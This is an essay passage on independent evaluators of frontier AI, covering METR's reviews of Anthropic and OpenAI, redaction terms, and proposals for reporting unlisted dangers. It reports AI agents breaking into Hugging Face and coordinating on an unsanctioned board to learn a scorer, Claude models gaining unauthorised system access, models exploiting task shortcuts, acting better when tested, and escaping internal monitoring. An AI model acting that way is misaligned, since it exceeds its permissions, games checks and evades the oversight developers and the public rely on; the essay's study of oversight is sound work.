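This editorial rule is sensible for most purposes. An evaluator that published every suspicion would soon publish some false ones, and METR dropped a claim only if it was both weakly supported and irrelevant to the review. But the first sign of an uncovered harm often meets both conditions. A wage inspector who sees a cracked column can't prove that the building is unsafe, and the column has nothing to do with wages. Under METR's rule, the inspector could leave the crack out of the public report, and the people in the building would not learn of it, though the company might be told privately.

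### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that the danger from its models is low, and METR reviews the argument. Anthropic therefore chooses the question METR examines, much as an Illinois developer will write the framework for its own audit. For the first of these reviews, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see what would be withheld from the public.

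In March 2026, METR reviewed whether misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning actions its developer did not intend, could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It also reported some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic had missed in its own assessment, and suspected there was more. It worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

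METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, is harsher. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone.

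METR answered the question Anthropic had set, and in the same document it also criticised that question. Anthropic's argument dealt with the full automation of research, and METR pointed out that AI could speed up AI research considerably, and dangerously, before automating all of it. METR's approach is close to what an auditor should do about a harm the standard doesn't cover. METR could raise the danger Anthropic's question missed without leaving its remit because it was a version of the one under review. METR also published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended the original, so readers could see what it thought of the report before Anthropic changed it.

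The October review had the least favourable terms of 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the text. They had access only to Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during Anthropic's review of the draft.

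METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low in July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do much harm. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version persuaded METR that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could learn this only because METR had seen both versions and Anthropic let it publish the difference.

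The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August report under review, lists eight claims in the argument about misalignment. The seventh is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has considered the right ways for things to go wrong. A reviewer who notices an unlisted danger can argue that this claim is false, just as an accountant under ISAE 3000 can object that criteria are incomplete. The objection then falls within the review the company asked for. This works only for dangers from misalignment, since the claim belongs to that part of the report.

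### More access and heavier redactions

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Three weeks later, METR published two documents about Anthropic's automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought that models from July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

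METR could now share its main conclusions about risk freely, but not most of the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with the disclosure that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason in a field where speed is part of the danger, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. They are more of a problem because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't examine it to choose between them.

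The agreement let METR say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In Illinois the developer will describe its own redactions. It is better for the evaluator to describe them, since it knows what the evidence meant and has less reason to play it down.

One unredacted comparison suggests why an outsider needs to read both the public and private versions. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two but called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement fairly summarized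 the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which mattered more than the estimate because 1.97 is so close to two.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer marked their tasks.

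OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators had to answer seven questions about what the agents did and how they reasoned. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation of the incident, and its plans to prevent another. Readers most need this excluded material to judge whether July's attack was part of a pattern.

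The boundary affected what the investigators published as well as what they looked for. Some of their data ran past 13 July, but they ended their graphs on that date because OpenAI had chosen it as the end of the review's scope. They told readers where they had stopped, and readers probably missed little, since traffic on the main message board had fallen sharply by then. Still, the omitted data was about agents that had just attacked another company.

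OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the public report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They wrote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced their judgement in drafting and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims.

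OpenAI also gave the investigators more access than it had planned. After they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. They spent six days on the premises instead of the planned two. An evaluator who explains in writing what is missing can therefore get more access, at least when the missing material would help answer a question the company has already accepted.

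Even so, three people could not read all of the transcripts, which numbered over a thousand and were extremely long. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI, and called these agents "often-unreliable". Relying on agents is a particular problem for harms that no clause covers. An agent searching transcripts for evidence on seven questions may do that well and still miss a danger outside those questions that a person reading slowly would have found odd.

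### The incident Anthropic found while preparing for METR

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

In August, Anthropic staff found a fourth case while assembling transcripts to share with METR, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had relied on an AI agent and missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

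So METR did not discover the incident, and on Anthropic's account it came to light without any METR researcher having to read the transcripts. Companies can prepare for an inspection by hiding evidence, as PIP did with its industrial silicone, but they can also prepare by checking their files before someone else does. The benefit of that checking doesn't appear in any evaluator's findings, and it probably depends on the evaluator asking for raw records. A reviewer who asked only for a finished risk report would have given Anthropic no reason to go back through the transcripts.

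The fourth incident also weakens one of the reasons METR gave in March. METR had been reassured by Claude Opus 4.6's weeks of public use without a major incident, but this incident happened in January and involved an early version of that model. It occurred in a test, not in public use, so METR's statement was not wrong. But Anthropic took seven months to find the incident in its own records, so a few weeks without known incidents was weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

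### A danger outside the question

Suppose a METR researcher, while studying the risk of a rogue deployment, reads an internal test in which a model persuades strangers to hand over their savings. The researcher could put this in the company's private report, as most auditors would, but the test is non-public, so the company can keep it out of the public report. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which were about rogue deployments. METR could therefore truthfully publish its usual statement that the company had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

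The researcher's best option is to connect persuasion to rogue deployments. A model that can persuade strangers to hand over their savings might also persuade an engineer to switch off a monitor, which would be relevant to rogue deployments. The redaction would then affect the conclusions, and METR could mention it. An Illinois auditor would have to make a similar argument to fit persuasion into that state's legal definition of catastrophic risk. Some dangers can't be connected in this way, and people should be able to report them without inventing a link.

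The companies' powers over publication varied a good deal between METR's projects.

| METR's work in 2026 | The question | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Could agents inside the companies start a rogue deployment? | Redact its own non-public information, or leave unannounced before approving any for release |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | How did the agents behave and reason before 14 July? | Redact non-public information, apart from the broad scope and terms |
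| Review of Anthropic's misalignment case, October | Is the risk as low as Anthropic argues? | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research, November | How much is AI speeding up AI research? | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

Of the four sets of terms, November's are the best for a harm the standard doesn't cover, because METR could at least announce that Anthropic had removed something, though readers still wouldn't learn what it was. METR could also disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, but that wouldn't help if the harm had no bearing on those findings.

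### The argument over keeping access

METR argues that if it didn't accept these terms, outsiders would see very little. Nobody can force a company to hand over its models' raw reasoning, and a company that regretted inviting METR would be slower to invite anyone else. METR called the May report a step towards risk assessments that others could repeat, and wants future ones to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose. Deep access has also produced findings that must have been unwelcome to companies. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that in a pilot at OpenAI, METR found several ways for AI agents to escape the company's internal monitoring.

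Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies' safety claims are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Instead, Cotra argues, investigators should form their own hypotheses, look for evidence in any way they can think of, and publish as much of it as possible so that others can judge it. Cotra works at METR and took part in the Hugging Face investigation, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

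For harms that the standard doesn't cover, this is a better model than checking a company against its own claims, because it gives the investigator a reason to look beyond them. Publishing the evidence also lets other people spot dangers that the evaluator misses. Bureau Veritas photographed the illegal floors at Rana Plaza without following them up, and an engineer who saw those photographs might have asked about the floors. Redactions make this harder. In November, readers got METR's conclusions but not most of the evidence in which they might have noticed something else.

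Critics think METR gives up too much for its access. One reader of the May report commented on METR's Substack that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks independence, has too few staff and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

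The published reviews don't support the harshest version of this criticism. If dependence on access had corrupted METR as fees corrupted the auditors in Gujarat, METR would probably have found companies' evidence sound. Instead it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, when Anthropic could have vetoed the review. But Anthropic had asked for METR's opinion on those questions, so it could hardly be surprised to get one. Dependence is more likely to affect how METR handles a weak and awkward finding on another subject, and in its account of the May report, METR describes dropping claims of roughly that kind.

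Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and wrote that the evaluators' role would include reporting incidents. A bank can't remove its supervisor for raising an unwelcome subject. Even the accountant who audits a British bank has a duty to report to the regulator, and legal protection for doing so. An evaluator at Anthropic who found an unlisted danger could report it to Anthropic, and to the public as far as the redactions allowed, but Anthropic could withdraw the evaluator's invitation.

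## Proposals for AI auditors who find an unlisted dangerous capability

An evaluator inside an AI company needs the company's goodwill to stay there and, usually, to publish. Several proposals from between 2024 and 2026 would make evaluators less dependent on that goodwill. They differ most in what they would allow or require an evaluator to do about a dangerous capability that nobody had listed in advance.

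### Widening the scope during the audit

The fullest proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose more than 40 authors include several from METR. They want auditors to check developers' safety claims and judge developers' practices against regulations and industry best practice. Audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

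These categories are much wider than Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk, so fewer dangers would be unlisted. For example, a model that could talk strangers out of their savings would count as a misuse risk, and the auditor wouldn't have to show that it might kill 50 people or cause $1 billion of losses in a single incident.

For the rest, auditors could "adjust scope as issues emerge" and set their own criteria, whereas a certifier under ISO/IEC 17021-1 can only ask the client to agree to a wider scope. But a developer that had agreed to an eight-week audit of its defences against hackers might have to pay for a study of persuasion as well, and would probably try to rule that out in the contract. One compromise would be to reserve a tenth of the agreed time for unexpected findings.

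Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. An auditor who learned of a new capability could then announce that a conclusion had lapsed, without publishing the reason. Certifiers can already warn buyers in a similar way by suspending a certificate.

Evaluators who work inside a company for months are more likely to find something unexpected. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs that they are deceiving their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly and "clear escalation mechanisms"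 in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

However, access alone doesn't give an evaluator a reason to follow up a surprising result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or disprove a developer's own safety claims about models that covertly work against the developer. An evaluator who was checking a claim about monitoring and noticed a remarkable result on persuasion would then have to set aside the assigned work to pursue it.

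Companies may also offer less access than they promised. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Two weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation based on five principles, two of which are "testing and auditing" and "embedded evaluators".

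### Which proposals would send the finding to a government

Anthropic had already put some of this into a confidential draft bill, which it had been showing to members of Congress and which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have to report any "imminent enumerated risk" to it within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

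This is a real duty to tell a government, but it would not cover most unlisted dangers. The risk has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls, so large-scale fraud by persuasion would not qualify on its own. Another problem is that the 72-hour deadline apparently runs from the end of the assessment. An evaluator who found an imminent danger in the first week of a two-month assessment could therefore wait until the end to report it, and in a continuous assessment of the kind GovAI recommends, the 72 hours might never start.

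Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after AI safety advocates attacked it. Their main complaint was about the government's power to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. A bill of some kind may have a better chance from January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House to respond coolly.

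Under the policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, developers would report serious incidents to a government agency within 15 days, while evaluators would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report. Evaluators could publish their concerns freely as long as they revealed no confidential information. The framework covers four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

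Its section on whistleblowers might help an evaluator more. It would forbid retaliation against "persons who report in good faith" to the agency, and would forbid contracts that restrict such reports. "Persons" is broader than the "covered employee" of the Illinois law, and the section mentions "serious public safety risks" without limiting them to the four on the list. An evaluator who found an unlisted danger could therefore argue that the section allows them to report it to the agency. The developer could reply that another section binds evaluators to secrecy. A bill could settle this with one sentence stating that no confidentiality term applies to a good-faith report to the agency.

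Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a summary or a redacted report and give the full version to the company's executives, its board and, "in some cases, regulatory bodies". In Illinois, by contrast, the state will receive the redacted copy. Giving the board the full version matters because the managers who run a safety programme may be reluctant to pass on a finding that would delay a release.

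Two earlier proposals borrow from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell the people who can fix it before telling the public. In 2024 Joe O'Brien and colleagues suggested doing the same for "dual-use" capabilities, those with both beneficial and dangerous uses. Whoever found such a capability would report it to a government clearing house, which would pass important reports to the agencies and companies best able to respond. Reporting could be voluntary, compulsory or a mixture. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard report forms for flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who look for them, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone the flaw affects.

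| Proposal | Would an auditor tell a government? | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Yes, as a duty, after the assessment ends | Imminent risks from three listed sources |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Apparently allowed by the section on whistleblowers | Serious risks to public safety, on a generous reading |
| Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 | In some cases, by sending the full report | Four broad categories, with room to add more |
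| O'Brien and colleagues, 2024 | Yes, as a duty or by choice | Dual-use capabilities that threaten public safety |
| Longpre and colleagues, 2025 | By choice, where a government is among those affected | Flaws in general-purpose AI systems |

Other documents focus on how evaluators should work. The AEF-1 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. NAAIMES (2026), a network that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published best practice for outside evaluators to help build trust in advanced AI.

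Massachusetts might soon require outsiders to test AI models as well as read about them. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that, under a provision the state Senate has approved, independent evaluators would have to check the most capable models for catastrophic risks. The provision is part of an economic development bill that has been in negotiation since July. The House version has no AI provisions, and the bill will fail if the two chambers don't agree by 5 January.

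### The developers' position

AI companies generally describe outside evaluation as a way to confirm what they have already found. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include the leading developers, sees third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independence and supplement a company's expertise "where appropriate", which for now is usually the company's decision.

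OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments "protect against blind spots". An unlisted dangerous capability is a clear example of a blind spot. But the more detailed guidance in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is about testing a claim chosen beforehand: that a model can do a certain task, that a safeguard resists a certain attack, or that one model outperforms another. The playbook says evaluators should explain which claim they tested, how hard they pushed the model, and what they did to rule out misleading results.

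The playbook contains no advice on handling a danger unrelated to the claim, and it doesn't mention telling a government. These omissions are weak evidence that OpenAI would oppose a duty to report such dangers, because the document is about method. But they leave evaluators with no shared expectation to cite when they raise something unwelcome. A developer could easily set one by naming a senior person to receive unexpected findings and promising a written answer.

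### How sure an auditor should be before reporting

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a new model could run a huge fraud with little human help. Whether to report this depends on four things: the probability that the danger is real (p), the harm if it is real and nobody acts (H), the chance that a report would prevent that harm (r), and the damage a false alarm would do (C).

On average, a report prevents p × r × H of harm and causes (1 − p) × C of needless cost. Reporting is worthwhile when the harm prevented exceeds the needless cost, which happens when p is greater than C ÷ (C + r × H). The figures below are invented for illustration.

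| | Warn the public | Tell a regulator in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the danger is real (H) | $500 million | $500 million |
| Chance that the report prevents it (r) | 20% | 10% |
| Cost of a false alarm (C) | $50 million | $2 million |
| Report if the probability is above | 33% | 3.8% |

A false public alarm may lead the company to delay a useful product and lose customers for no reason, while a false confidential alarm mostly wastes the time of some officials and engineers. So a confidential report makes sense on much weaker evidence than a public one, even though it is only half as likely to work in this example.

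If the evaluator puts the probability at 10%, a public warning would prevent $10 million of harm on average and cost $45 million. A confidential report would prevent $5 million and cost $1.8 million. The public warning is better only if the probability is above about 49%, when its greater chance of working outweighs its greater cost.

Nobody can estimate the probability of an unfamiliar danger to the nearest percentage point, but the two thresholds differ by a factor of almost nine, so a confidential channel would keep its advantage despite some large errors in the inputs. Both thresholds fall as the potential harm grows. With $5 billion at stake, the threshold for a confidential report falls to 0.4%, and an evaluator who followed the formula mechanically would report almost every odd result.

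The value of r is how much this report raises the chance of prevention. It is small if the developer's own staff have already told the regulator, or if the regulator can't do anything.

The evaluator's own incentives are quite different. If it reports, it may lose its access or face a lawsuit, while the benefit goes to strangers who will never know they were in danger. It might therefore rationally keep quiet even at a probability of 90%. A duty to report changes these incentives by penalising silence, and a safe harbour does so by reducing the risks of reporting.

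### Objections to a duty to report

The case for a duty to report is strongest when the duty is narrow. An evaluator who comes across evidence of a serious danger during the agreed work would have to report it confidentially to a designated government body, whether or not the danger was on a list. The evaluator would not have to search for such dangers.

Even this could produce many false alarms, because test results are easy to misread. The OpenAI playbook gives an example from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4. The model first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When human reviewers found that it had exploited shortcuts in some of them, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator who had called an official on the first day would have overstated the result by a factor of two. Frequent false alarms would also make officials pay less attention to reports. In the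 example above, if the chance that any one confidential report prevented the harm fell to 1%, the threshold would rise from 3.8% to 29%.

The risk of overstating a danger is a reason to check before reporting, and the playbook describes most of the checks. Brundage and colleagues would also give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, which could take a few days when the danger isn't imminent. But tests commonly understate dangers too, so an evaluator who waits for certainty may be relying on a result that is too low. When the UK AI Security Institute raised a model's computing budget tenfold in a test of hacking skills, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget.

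Reporting a dangerous capability can also spread it. Criminals who had not thought of using a model for fraud might read that it is extremely good at fraud, and each additional person who handles the details might leak them. A duty to tell a government in confidence avoids the first problem and reduces the second, particularly if the initial report describes only the type of danger and the strength of the evidence. The evaluator can withhold the exact prompts until someone with the right security arrangements asks for them.

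A software company can usually release a fix for a flaw, after which publishing the flaw does little harm. But an AI developer may have no way to make a model less persuasive and keep it useful, and competitors' models may have the same ability within months. The clearing house would therefore need to warn other developers, and some reports might have to stay secret for a long time. The government might also want a highly persuasive model for its own purposes, which is a good reason to let an outside body, such as a legislature's audit office, see how officials handled each report.

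If evaluators had a duty to report unlisted dangerous capabilities, companies might refuse to let them in, and the public might end up knowing less. This is a serious objection for evaluators like METR that depend on an invitation. A company could also keep an evaluator but tell its own staff to say as little as possible to them.

The objection to a duty to report is much weaker once the law requires evaluation. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. If every qualified evaluator had the same duty, a company could not escape it by choosing another evaluator. The company could still look for one that rarely noticed anything, but Anthropic's framework suggests that an agency could prevent this by rating evaluators and assigning the best of them to developers at random,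 much as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. Until evaluation is compulsory, writing a right to report confidentially into each agreement would be wiser than imposing a duty on volunteers.

Auditors may also judge matters they don't understand. A specialist in hacking who sees a model discuss a virus may be unable to tell a textbook passage from a dangerous recipe. As with the wage inspector and the cracked column, the auditor's duty should be to describe what happened, explain why it might matter and leave the judgement to others. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organisations fill gaps in their knowledge by working in consortia. The hacking specialist could then ask a biologist before calling anyone, provided the confidentiality terms allowed it. Some dangers will still go unreported, because the duty covers only what auditors notice and they will sometimes lack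 the expertise to recognise a danger.

The hardest objection to answer at present is that nobody is ready to act on the report. In the United States, the obvious recipient is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. An evaluator might reasonably wonder who would read a report that embarrassed a company the administration was close to, or a company it disliked.

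The recipient may also lack the power to respond. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only for an imminent risk from one of the three listed sources. One option in the company's June framework would let the agency act only on specified violations, which would not include the agency's own judgment that a model was dangerous. These limits protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but an official who received a well-founded warning about fraud could not block the model on that basis.

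Officials could still question the developer, warn banks about a new kind of fraud, and ask legislators to add persuasion to the list. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement California's AI law, treats producing evidence about risks as the law's main purpose and recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Reports of unlisted dangers would be among the most valuable evidence of that kind, since they would show where the list was out of date.

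These uses justify allowing evaluators to report now, but a duty to report should probably wait until some office has the staff to read the reports, a deadline for replying and the power to demand information. New Jersey, for example, assigns a case manager to each urgent hazard on contaminated land. Without a recipient like that, a duty would mainly expose evaluators to punishment for not sending reports that nobody would read.

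### Lawsuits, safe harbours and insurance

Silence is usually the legally safer choice for AI evaluators in general, as it is for auditors in Illinois. A developer can sue an evaluator for breach of confidence, while victims of an unlisted danger would first have to prove that the evaluator owed them a duty of care, which the Rana Plaza claimants could not do. The developer also has more money for lawyers and can identify its loss more easily.

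Victims who win in court may still collect little, because many AI evaluators are charities or small firms and the harms could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose an evaluator has $10 million in assets and $5 million of insurance, and a court orders it to pay for the whole $500 million fraud in the earlier example. The victims would get 3 cents for each dollar they lost, and the evaluator would close. Liability beyond $15 million would also add little deterrence, because the evaluator couldn't pay more than that. After the cantaloupe outbreak, PrimusLabs similarly had an insurance policy that covered only a fraction of the claims.

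Raising the amount evaluators could owe would therefore do little for victims. As with dam inspections after Brumadinho, it might also drive out careful firms and leave the work to firms with almost nothing to lose.

Several groups want safe harbours instead. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, an account of a workshop at the university's AI institute, records a call for legal protection for outside evaluators. Such proposals can cover both investigating and passing on the result. A researcher who tries to make a public chatbot misbehave may break its terms of use and lose the account or face a lawsuit. An evaluator working under contract has permission to investigate and mainly needs protection for passing on the result.

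Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, but only for auditors who comply with "established best practices", and they say the protection must not create a "liability gap". The compliance condition makes sense for ordinary testing, but there may be no established practice for assessing an unlisted danger. A developer could then argue that the evaluator's method was unorthodox and that the protection didn't apply. For a confidential warning to a regulator, it would be better to require only good faith and a reasonable belief that the danger might be serious, as British law does for bank auditors. Section 10A, which protects American accountants who report to the SEC, doesn't even require good faith.

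The safe harbour for reports should not cover the rest of an evaluator's work. If an evaluator tests a safeguard carelessly and declares it sound, having written to the regulator about the model's persuasive abilities should not excuse the error. The safe harbour also should not protect an evaluator who knew about a danger and told nobody, because it is meant to make reporting safer than staying silent.

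The gap that Brundage and colleagues warn about could leave the victims of a disaster with no compensation, because the developer, the evaluator and the evaluator's insurer may each have a good defence. The developer could say that an independent evaluator examined the model and raised no concerns. The evaluator could reply that the danger was outside its scope and that the law protects it anyway. Its insurer could point to an exclusion for AI.

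The simplest way to prevent this is to keep the developer liable whatever the evaluator did, since the developer built the model, chose to release it and has the money. Anthropic's framework includes part of this, as complying with a federal system of testing and audits would give a developer no immunity from state-law claims and no presumption in its favour. Victims could also use a confidential warning as evidence against a developer that ignored it, which gives companies a strong incentive to act on such warnings.

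Insurance could help if insurers were willing to sell it. Some have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject those requests quickly. They also want public bodies to buy only from frontier developers whose insurance explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer that may have to pay for a disaster has good reason to want evaluators' warnings, and could insist on seeing them before setting a price.

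Insurance for the evaluators themselves is harder to arrange. Insurers have few past claims from which to calculate a premium, and one flaw in a popular model could lead to thousands of claims at once. If the law required every evaluator to hold a large policy, small charities might be unable to afford one. The developer could buy the policy, but that would make the evaluator more dependent on the developer. A plan published by Tech Policy Press would have frontier developers pay into a common fund for independent assessments. The same fund could buy insurance for all the evaluators it paid, so that no single developer could threaten an evaluator's insurance after an unwelcome report.
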